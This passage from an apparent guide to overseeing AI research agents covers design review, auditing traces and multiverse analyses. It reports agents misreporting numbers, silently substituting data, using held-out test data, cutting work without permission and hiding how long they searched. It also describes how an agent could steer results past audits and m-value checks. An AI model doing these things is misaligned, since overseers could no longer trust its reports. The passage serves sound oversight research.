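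AI reviewers can do some of this work, but they are less reliable when an agent can resubmit its design. Suppose an AI reviewer passes a certain kind of biased design 30% of the time and judges each version independently. If the agent submits five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The overseer should log every version, limit the number of attempts and show human reviewers the rejected versions along with the accepted one. Fixed rules, such as requiring equal tuning budgets, can screen out the simplest cases before review.

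The AI reviewer may also share the agent's preferences, especially if both run on the same model. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams all using the same model with the same defaults could produce a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent. A reviewer model from another company may help, though both models may have learned the same habits from the same literature.

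People therefore still need to read a random sample of the designs the AI reviewer passed, and every design behind an important decision. They also need enough practice to disagree with an agent. In interviews with 17 scientists for the research institute Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), an early-career biologist described deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. A company that relies on human design review has a similar reason to let its reviewers plan some studies themselves.

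## Checking the finished study against the full record of the work

An agent can depart from an approved design once a study is under way, so the overseer has to compare the finished report with the trace, which is the full record of the agent's work. The trace includes code, logs, abandoned runs and stated reasons. Human researchers seldom leave such a complete record, but an agent works by sending commands to a computer, which can store them all.

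### The steps of an audit

An overseer can work through the record in six steps.

1. Obtain the registered plan, the code, the logs, the raw outputs and every abandoned run.
2. Count the analyses that the agent ran on the outcome data, and compare the count with the plan.
3. Match each reported number to the run that produced it.
4. List every departure from the plan, including those that the report discloses.
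5. For each departure, check whether the agent had already seen results when it made the change.
6. Work out which way each departure moved the result, if necessary by rerunning the analysis with only that choice reversed.

*FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers and a review standard that partly overlaps with this kind of check. Under the standard, reviewers should compare each paper with its code, experiment logs and raw data, and look for eight kinds of integrity failure.

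The first step can fail because the agent hands over too little. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems set by scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. Of the 135 resulting papers, 128 came with inadequate files or records, although the agents were instructed to include items such as a plan dated before the evaluation, training logs for each run and a list of attempted work. An overseer should therefore have separate software save every command and output as it occurs, in a place the agent cannot edit.

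An agent's own checklist is a poor substitute for the plan. In one of these projects, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of method at two sizes, but the script that launched its experiments included them at only one size. The agent then built its completeness check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

Matching numbers to outputs is also difficult. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the same papers. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The agent had sometimes reported the baseline's score as the new method's, or one run's score as the average of several. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the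 unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files, then tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were sound. An overseer can therefore accept the numbers that both certify and send the rest to a person, without assuming those are false.

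### An audit of the invented study

Suppose the reviewer of the invented study approved a plan that gave both training methods an equal search for settings. The agent's report still gives the familiar result of 120 deceptive answers under the old method and 90 under the new one. The log contains these entries.

| Time | What the agent did | Deceptive answers, old and new | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
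| Monday 09:00 | Filed the plan: 40 settings per method, 1,000 role-played scenarios, judge A, no exclusions, one test | No results yet | – |
| Monday 11:30 | Halved the training batch size for both methods after running out of memory | No results yet | – |
| Wednesday 10:00 | Ran the planned comparison | 95 and 84 of 1,000 | 0.39 |
| Wednesday 10:40 | Repaired a script that had misread six of judge A's labels | 95 and 90 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
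| Wednesday 11:15 | Relabelled every answer with judge B | 104 and 93 of 1,000 | 0.41 |
| Wednesday 11:50 | Returned to judge A and dropped refusals | 95 and 90 of 950 | 0.70 |
| Thursday 09:20 | Restored refusals and retrained the old method at its published settings | 120 and 90 of 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Thursday 09:45 | Wrote the report, citing "comparability with earlier work" | – | – |

The study would pass a check of its reported numbers, which match Thursday's output exactly, but fail a check of how many analyses were run. The plan allowed one test and the agent ran five, which lowers the corrected threshold to 0.01. The overseer can reach a verdict without this correction, because the log contains the result of the planned comparison. With the script repaired, that comparison gives 95 against 90, which does not meet the decision rule.

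Some departures matter more than others. The agent changed the batch size for both methods before it had any results, so this is unlikely to be steering. It repaired the script after a disappointing result, but the repair made the new method look worse. The overseer should accept a genuine correction whichever way it moves the result. It should also check whether the agent looked for errors only after unfavourable results, since an agent that does this will tend to leave in errors that make its results look better.

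The agent changed the judge and the exclusion rule after seeing results and left both changes out of the report. These changes had little effect on the estimate, but omitting them hides how long the agent searched. The agent returned to the published settings last, and this accounts for the whole reported effect, because it raised the old method's count from 95 to 120 and left the new method's at 90. The overseer can restore the planned comparison as the main result and list the other analyses as exploratory.

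The log may be incomplete, but an overseer can check it against records the agent does not control. These entries account for 3,000 labels from judge A: 2,000 for the planned comparison and 1,000 for the retrained old model. If the provider's bill shows 7,000, the agent obtained 4,000 labels outside the log, enough to compare both models on the two other test sets.

### Auditing the paper alone and with its logs

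Luo and colleagues measured how much the full record helps an auditor. In September 2025 they tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four flaws. Their artificial task requires a program to learn the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two kinds.

The first test examined how the systems chose test sets. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy ones, while Agent Laboratory tended to choose those at the top of the list. Luo and colleagues gave the 20 sets random five-letter names and shuffled them for each of 1,000 runs, then repeated the test without showing any earlier scores. Agent Laboratory still chose the first four sets in 79.6% of the runs in which it made a choice, so its preference had nothing to do with difficulty.

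The test for data leakage used flipped labels, so legitimate scores could not exceed about 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But in 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100% after using only part of the supplied data or generating its own. Agent Laboratory also invented a data set in one run. It recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log but did not mention the substitution in its paper.

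The test for metric misuse offered two equally valid accuracy scores and added errors that lowered one more than the other. Which scores Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in the instructions. When the shape-based score came first, the system reported only that score in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the higher one. When the colour-based score came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

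In the fourth test, for post-hoc selection, the systems strongly favoured good-looking results. Researchers in machine learning normally choose between versions of a method on validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. Both systems instead use an internal scoring step that has access to the test results when it picks which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Each system made 200 choices under each condition.

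| System | Experiment chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

This is a simple example of design-level bias. The system really obtained the test score it reports, but the score is partly luck because the system used the test data to choose the best of five experiments. The paper describes only that experiment, so readers need the log to see the other four.

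Luo and colleagues then asked whether an AI auditor could find the four flaws. They assembled 200 cases for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without, and edited code and logs by hand where the flaw was too rare. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told what to look for. It judged each case once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
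|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test sets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Giving it the full record raised the share of flaws it caught from 47% to 78% and lowered its false alarm rate from 44% to 30%. This is good evidence for requiring logs and code, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences do so.

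The remaining false alarms would be a serious burden in practice, where fewer than half of studies will have any given flaw. If one study in ten had it, an auditor with these error rates would raise about 78 correct warnings and 270 false ones per 1,000 studies. A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. But when Luo and colleagues planted a leak, they altered the logs to match, so the logs contained evidence of it. They caution that their methods may miss flaws that don't appear in the logs.

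### Making the record easier to search

A complete record is of little use if the auditor cannot find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, outputs and a written summary after every step. Separate audit agents can search these checkpoints, trace a claim to its source or rerun an analysis.

To test the design, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three systems that had built classifiers for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop. They altered 25 of each system's 50 claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. They then had AI auditors look for the altered claims and scored each auditor by F1, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor catches with the share of its flagged claims that were altered.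 A perfect audit scores 1.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 was 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's record and lower on the other two. Without any record, F1 fell to between 0.135 and 0.315, below the 0.67 that an auditor would score by calling every claim false.

The audits missed some errors because of how the records were organised. One altered report gave the share of the data that included a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 audits of Kosmos's record caught this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the data summary only referred to. All three audits of the coding agent's record missed the removal of a warning that the study had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence for this was spread across several unconnected experiments. Removing the warning is the alteration most like design-level bias, because without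 it a reader would trust an inflated score.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
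| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but with four people in each group its size is very uncertain. The second group had both a fuller record and an AI assistant, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. More importantly for an overseer, both tests used false statements that the record contradicts. Neither test shows whether an audit agent would object to an unfair baseline that the research agent reports accurately, since the record would not contradict that report.

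One discovery did concern how the research was conducted. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent, while building a model of protein mutations, had downloaded test data it was not supposed to use. Queen and colleagues identified the round when this happened, restored the checkpoint from the end of the previous round, blocked the download and reran the rounds that followed. If they had had only the final paper, they would have had to either discard the project or trust it.

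### What audits of many studies found

In larger collections of AI-run studies, mismatches between the paper and the work are far more common than recorded design faults. Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, found integrity defects in 114 of their 135 papers, and a single paper could have several.

| Defect | Papers | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 90 | Misreporting |
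| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Misreporting |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Misreporting |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 | Design |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Design or interpretation |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Misreporting that affects the comparison |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 | Fabrication |

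A paper failed if it failed a single check, and some of the failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and in another case the agent claimed ten repetitions but had run nine. But 104 papers would still have failed if Lee and colleagues had required papers to pass only 90% of the checks. The counts for design faults may understate the problem, because the scientists had already fixed parts of each study, such as the experimental setting, which left the agents fewer ways to bias it.

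Stronger agents made fewer mistakes of every kind. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. The top three never misreported a baseline or drew a misleading comparison, but each used held-out data during development at least once, for a total of five times.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the individual checks behind these verdicts. Checks on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, compared with 8% for honest treatment of baselines and 5% for selective reporting. The 5% figure is reassuring only if the AI judge was good at noticing omissions. They also summarise a case study by Owen (2026), *InnovationEval*, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set and disclosed this in passing or not at all. The numbers were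 real, but only the transcripts showed how the agents had chosen them. After Owen removed the gains from selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

Many faults begin with an agent's lax checks on its own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects and found lax checks in 58. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement and either reported it as a limitation or carried on regardless. In 21, it reduced the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. An easier comparison can directly bias a study, so an auditor should list departures from the requirements even when the agent admits them.

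Kirgis and colleagues found similar behaviour when they read the logs of their two projects. They identified five recurring failures: poor judgement of what makes research publishable, unimaginative responses to flaws in the design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions. These weaken a study, but most do not favour one conclusion. The choice of examples in the persona project might have favoured one. The agent's own reviewer complained that the traits it studied were hand-picked and amounted to "the friendliest possible case". The agents typically responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the design.

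The logs also showed that helper agents invented or misrepresented a result five times. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, as its instructions required. Auditors should therefore look closely at the points where one agent passes results to another. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reading logs involves discretion, and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others. An overseer who suspects an agent faces the same risk, and can reduce it by having one person list the departures before another works out which side they favour.

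The largest collection comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Other agents recomputed main findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

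The agents' interpretation was much less reliable. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof that no effect existed. Checking figures against a ledger cannot reveal this bias, because the figures are correct and the conclusion is wrong. An agent would make the same mistake if it concluded from the invented study's p-value of 0.70 that the new method is useless.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replication. The AI raters who made the comparison saw only the text of the papers.

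Elsewhere in the project, reading the text alone was a weak audit. Referees without access to the code caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those disclosed the limitation. An agent editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Because referees' severity ratings are only a rough guide, the overseer of the invented study should likewise rerun the analysis for each doubtful choice.

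### What a clean record leaves open

A trace records what an agent ran, and may contain no sign of an analysis the agent never considered. If the agent planned an unfair baseline from the start and a reviewer approved it, there would be no departures from the plan to list, and the baseline would pass all six steps of the audit. To catch it, the overseer would have to use knowledge from outside the log to identify which reasonable options are missing.

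The reasons an agent gives in a trace also need caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect the process that produced their answers. In the invented study, the timing counts against "comparability with earlier work", because the agent gave this reason only after the planned comparison and two alternatives had failed. When an agent admits to a questionable practice in its trace, that deserves more weight than a reason it gives to justify its choices. The transcripts in Owen's case study showed that the agents knew they were selecting their best results, and it is hard to explain innocently why a paper would leave that out.

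The length of the full record is a practical obstacle to checking it. *Symposium* (2026) points out that an agent can now plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Kimi K3 took a median of 4,409 recorded steps per paper. Automating the check does not always solve the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not run their software checker on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the files were too large or took too long to process.

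An overseer with limited time can start from the main claim and trace it backwards, but should also check a random sample of the other numbers, which may be reported less carefully. Claude Opus 5.5 did well when an AI judge checked whether numbers were traceable, but the judge checked only two or three items per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program checked all the numbers and could certify only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline figures more carefully than the rest, though they have not confirmed this.

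More auditors, or better ones, will not find every flaw. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors, with their findings pooled, at least partly identified 17 of 33 planted flaws. Two leading AI auditors also each identified 17 at least partly.

Like an AI reviewer of designs, an AI auditor may share the agent's blind spots. Maier reports this problem among the 936 agents, many of which ran on the same families of models. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) guards against it by having a reviewer from another model family rerun each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. This should help with errors peculiar to one family, but even an independent reviewer can miss errors if it is weak.

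The choice of auditor also affects the verdict. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark and was also the agent with the best score. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the papers, it ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed 12 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two auditors disagreed on 8 of the 30. An overseer who uses two auditors from different companies can have a person first check the papers on which they disagree, along with a random sample of those that both passed.

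## Comparing the reported result with the results of other defensible analyses

If an agent ran only one analysis and reported it faithfully, an audit of its log will find nothing wrong, even if almost any other reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. The overseer has to run the other analyses to find that out. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible analyses, or a large sample of them, and shows the spread of results.

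### From a list of choices to a spread of results

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing two published studies of fertility, religion and politics. In the first study, of 275 women, single women were less religious in the fertile part of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed five choices the original researchers had made in preparing the data. Where possible, they took alternatives to those choices from the same researchers' other papers, so that the researchers would find it hard to dismiss them as unreasonable.

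| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as fertile | 5 |
| How to estimate the date of the next period | 2 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether, and how, to exclude women with irregular cycles | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

The options can be combined in 180 ways, but 60 of these combinations are inconsistent. For example, one excludes women based on the cycle length they reported, then estimates their next period from a different length computed from their dates. Steegen et al. ran the same test on each of the remaining 120 combinations, and only 7 results were significant. They concluded that the effect was too fragile to take seriously.

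The results of the second study, of 502 women, were less clear. For religiosity, 88 of 210 paths were significant, and for social attitudes about half were. When results are this mixed, it helps to find which choice changes them. For social attitudes, it was mainly the definition of "single". One questionnaire option, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. The effect was almost always significant when women who chose this option were counted as single, and almost never when they were counted as being in a relationship. A new study with a clearer question could settle how to classify them, which more analysis of the same data cannot do.

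Preregistration would not have exposed the problem. If a researcher registers one of the 120 paths, readers still learn nothing about the other 119.

### Testing the whole set at once

Steegen et al. did not offer a formal test of whether the analyses produced more significant results than chance would. A formula for such a test is hard to derive because the analyses share most of their data. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) instead shuffles the data to estimate how many significant results would occur by chance.

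Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The researchers listed 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data, leaving out invalid and redundant ones. They then drew a specification curve, a chart that sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks beneath each one the choices that produced it. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

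Agreement among 1,704 paths can arise by chance, because overlapping paths tend to err in the same direction. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and ran every path on each shuffled data set. Agreement as lopsided as in the real data was not unusual (p = 0.156). At least 37 significant results appeared in 425 of the 500 shuffled sets, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85. The hurricane data therefore contain no more evidence of a link than chance would produce.

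A second example, a field experiment, passed the test. Employers were less likely to call back fictitious applicants with distinctively Black names, and this result was significant on 85 of 90 paths. The shuffled data almost never produced that many significant paths (p < 0.002).

In the invented study of deceptive answers, the overseer could likewise shuffle the labels that mark each answer as coming from the old or new training method. This would show whether the set as a whole contains more than noise. It would not reveal that the baseline was untuned, because the lack of tuning produces a real difference between the two models.

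### The m-value

An overseer often has a single reported result and wants to know how typical it is. Miao and colleagues define the m-value as the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

m = 2 × min(share of paths at or below the reported result, share of paths at or above it)

If 10 of 1,000 paths give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 2 × 0.01, or 0.02. A result near the middle of the set has an m-value near 1. The formula doubles the smaller share because a result can be extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

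| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis path | The data |
| What varies | The data, as if someone repeated the study and there were no effect | The analysis path |
| What a small value means | Data like these would be unusual if there were no effect | This result is unusual among defensible analyses |

The p-value and the m-value can lead to sharply different conclusions about the same result. One human analysis of the immigration survey had a z-statistic of −12.2, so its p-value was practically zero, which rules out sampling noise as an explanation. But its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 1.5% of the paths in the comparison set gave a result at least as negative.

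A small m-value does not prove steering. If honest analysts picked their paths at random from the set, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one in twenty would fall below 0.05.

### How Agentic Bootstrap builds the comparison set

Computing an m-value requires a large set of defensible paths, which people rarely have time to produce. Miao and colleagues' procedure, Agentic Bootstrap, uses AI agents to produce the set in four steps.

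1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, plus one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents work under each description and log every model they fit, not only the one they would report.
3. A separate process critiques each logged model, repairs it where necessary and removes those with serious errors.
4. The remaining paths form the reference set, and the reported result's position among them gives its m-value.

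Agents with opposing beliefs widen the search because they try analyses that a neutral agent might never consider. For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted 100 models each, at a total cost of about $100. Of the roughly 6,000 models, 4,392 passed. One reference set can serve every claim about the same question and data.

About 71% of the estimates in the set were negative, and the middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a researcher could defend a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the limited sample size did.

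Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams within the set. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random choice. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results naturally lie further from the middle, but only 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses had an m-value that low.

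Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and an unfamiliar method can give an unusual result even if nobody chose it for that reason. The procedure also corrected the agents' standard errors. A human team that mistakenly treated people in the same country as independent would have got a standard error that was too small, and therefore an extreme z-statistic.

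To see whether the results depended on the agent system, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set of analyses with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets gave the same classification, above or below 0.05, for 93% of the human analyses. If each had flagged 13.5% at random, they would have agreed on about 77%, so the agreement was higher than chance would produce. But both systems had the same data and instructions, so they may have missed the same analysis paths.

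Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agent system, the assigned beliefs and the prompts, and that a repeat run may give a different value. Bertran and colleagues also found that their agents' results varied with the prompt and the model, and they recommend that researchers disclose prompts along with code and data. An overseer should also fix the whole procedure before seeing the reported result, because the choice of prompts is another way to steer the outcome.

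### The 36 paths of the invented study

Suppose the overseer of the invented study runs all 36 paths. Each cell below covers six paths (two judge models times three exclusion rules) and gives the new method's improvement in percentage points. A negative number means the new method did worse.

| Test set | Old method at its published settings | Old method after a thorough search |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played scenarios | 2.6 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
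| Short factual questions | 2.1 to 2.5 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Long multi-step tasks | 1.5 to 2.0 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

The agent reported an improvement of 3.0 points, the most favourable of the 36 results. Only one of the 36 paths is at or above that value, so m is 2/36, or about 0.056, the lowest score possible with 36 paths. With 40 paths, the most extreme result would score exactly 0.05, so a score below 0.05 requires at least 41 paths.

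A more cautious agent could have reported the ninth most favourable path, an improvement of 2.3 points on factual questions. Its m-value would be 2 × 9/36, or 0.5, which looks ordinary. But the result would still depend on the untuned baseline, since the improvement on factual questions almost vanishes after a proper search. An agent that always picks from the most favourable quarter of the paths, but avoids the most extreme ones, can steer every study without being flagged. A larger set doesn't prevent this, since the 26th most favourable result in a set of 1,000 paths has an m-value of 0.052.

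The table is more useful to the overseer than the m-value. It shows that the judge and the exclusion rule hardly matter, that the test set matters somewhat, and that tuning the old method removes most of the improvement. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display multiverses, describes a debate about their purpose. Scholars tend to argue that readers should use a multiverse to learn which choices matter, not to estimate the effect. The usual charts make this difficult, and so does the m-value, because it reduces the whole set to one position.

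A single analysis choice can also decide whether a published result holds. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers, each based on one of 13 natural experiments (events, such as rule changes, that affect some firms and not others). Across 62,409 analysis paths, an average of 25% gave an effect in the published direction with p below 0.10. For 16% of the claims that predicted a direction, switching one choice took the claim from holding on at least half of the paths to holding on at most a tenth. The most influential choice was most often how the outcome was defined.

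The low average does not mean that three-quarters of these findings are false, because for most papers the agents had to rebuild the data, often from newer versions of the databases, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates they tested. Among the claims they did reproduce, support fell from 81% on the paper's own path to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. This pattern would appear whether the researchers had picked the paths that favoured their claims or the paths that were best.

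### Which paths belong in the set

A spread of results is informative only if the paths are equally good. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts choices into three types. The examples below come from the invented study.

| Type of choice | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent): the options should give the same answer | Two judge models of equal accuracy | Keep both options in the set |
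| N (non-equivalent): one option is better justified | Tuning the old method as thoroughly as the new one, or leaving it untuned | Keep only the better option |
| U (uncertain): the options may differ, and nobody knows which is better | Role-played scenarios or long tasks, if it is unclear which resembles real use | Run separate sets and compare them |

Options for an analysis choice can be non-equivalent because one measures the thing of interest better, because they estimate different effects, or because one gives a more precise estimate. Researchers often overlook this and include every combination of options, so the number of poor analyses grows quickly with the number of choices. If a study has five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified.

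Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the danger by simulating data on 300 people, with the direct effect of inflammation on depression set at 0.20. They first mechanically combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from blood markers, 16 sets of adjustments and 4 rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 analyses. Only 27% of these were significant and the median effect was 0.01, so an overseer would probably have concluded that there was no effect.

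They then kept only the justified options. Combining several blood markers measures inflammation better than using one, so they dropped the single markers. They also chose not to adjust for fatigue, because inflammation and depression both cause it in the simulation, and adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the link between its causes. The six remaining paths were all significant, with effects between 0.14 and 0.16. These are somewhat below 0.20 because the blood markers are imperfect measures.

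A real researcher might not know what causes fatigue. If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue contributes to depression, estimating the direct effect of inflammation on depression requires adjusting for fatigue. That assumption gave another six paths, with effects between −0.04 and 0.01. The data could not show which assumption was right, but having two small sets reduced the disagreement to one question about causes, which had been hard to see among the 1,216 results in the large set.

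A typical result can be wrong, and the best analysis can also look extreme. A poor measure adds noise, which usually makes an effect look smaller. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a multiverse on teenagers' well-being and digital technology that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. For one 25-item questionnaire, they put the reliability (the share of variation that is signal, not noise) at about 0.80 for the full version and 0.14 for a single item. A correlation measured with the single item would be only about 42% as large as with the full version, since √(0.14/0.80) is 0.42. In a set with many shortened versions, the full questionnaire could give one of the largest correlations and receive a small m-value because it was the better measure.

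In the invented study, removing the paths with an untuned baseline leaves 18 paths, with results from −0.5 to 1.2 points. The agent's result of 3.0 is far outside that range. But if the overseer adds it to the set, its m-value is 2/19, or about 0.11, which would not be flagged. Well-justified sets are often small, and the m-value is of little use in small sets. Here the overseer can reject the comparison without it because the baseline is unfair.

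### Who chooses the paths

Whoever chooses the analyses for comparison can change the conclusion about the reported result. Suppose that result is the most extreme of 100, with an m-value of 0.02. An agent could hide this by adding two weak analyses with even more favourable results, for example by comparing the new method with an undertrained old model. The reported result would then rank third of 102, and its m-value would rise to 0.059.

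Padding can also make an ordinary result look like an outlier. The result that ranked ninth of 36 had an m-value of 0.5. If someone who dislikes it adds 330 noisy analyses that all fall below it, it becomes ninth of 366, and its m-value drops to 0.049. A larger set is therefore not necessarily better. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations. Auspurg argued that it overstated uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. *Agentic Path Maps* raises the separate concern that multiverses made by AI could give p-hackers many results to choose from.

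Even when nobody manipulates the reference set, the agents that build it may share a bias. If every agent has learned from the literature to run old methods at their published settings, every path in the set has the unfair baseline, and the inflated improvement looks normal. Assigning opposing beliefs may not help, because an agent that doubts the new method can have the same habit as one that believes in it. The risk is realistic, since all 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's earlier experiment on market data left out a method that most teams in a similar human study had used.

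Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, try to limit these problems by dividing the work among four agents. The first lists the choices that researchers could have made in a paper's analysis. The second removes invalid options and selects the right statistical test before anyone has an estimate. The third runs the remaining analyses, and the fourth must approve the code before anyone reads the results. The agents decide what is valid without seeing results, so they cannot remove an analysis because of the answer it gives.

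They applied this to ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The published direction of the effect mostly held, but its significance often did not. Five papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this. In three papers, the second agent rejected the option behind the headline result. Such a rejection may be correct, but the agent that judges validity has a great deal of power, so an overseer should read its reasons.

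One check on that power is to restore the rejected options and see what changes. When Gao and Xiao did this for 251 of the finance claims, average support rose only from 23% to 26%. The agents' exclusions therefore explain little of the low support overall, although they could still matter for a single paper. Another safeguard is to let more people propose analysis paths. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) sets out a procedure for this and demonstrates it on a project about how related words affect reading in many languages.

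For the invented study, the overseer could have a human expert and a second agent from another company each write a list of analysis paths before anyone sees results. The research agent should not be able to add or remove any paths. Where the two lists disagree, the overseer can report the results with and without the disputed paths. But if both lists leave out a tuned baseline, the combined set will also lack it.

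### What a reanalysis cannot vary

A multiverse usually starts from existing data. In the first fertility study, Steegen et al. could not try one way of estimating the next period because nobody had asked the women when they expected it. Simonsohn and colleagues kept the original list of Atlantic hurricanes, although adding weaker named tropical storms would have more than doubled the sample, explaining that few studies can expand their data so easily. If the list had been biased towards one conclusion, all 1,728 paths would have shared the bias. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a recent guide to the method, also note that researchers make discretionary choices when they collect data as well as when they analyse them.

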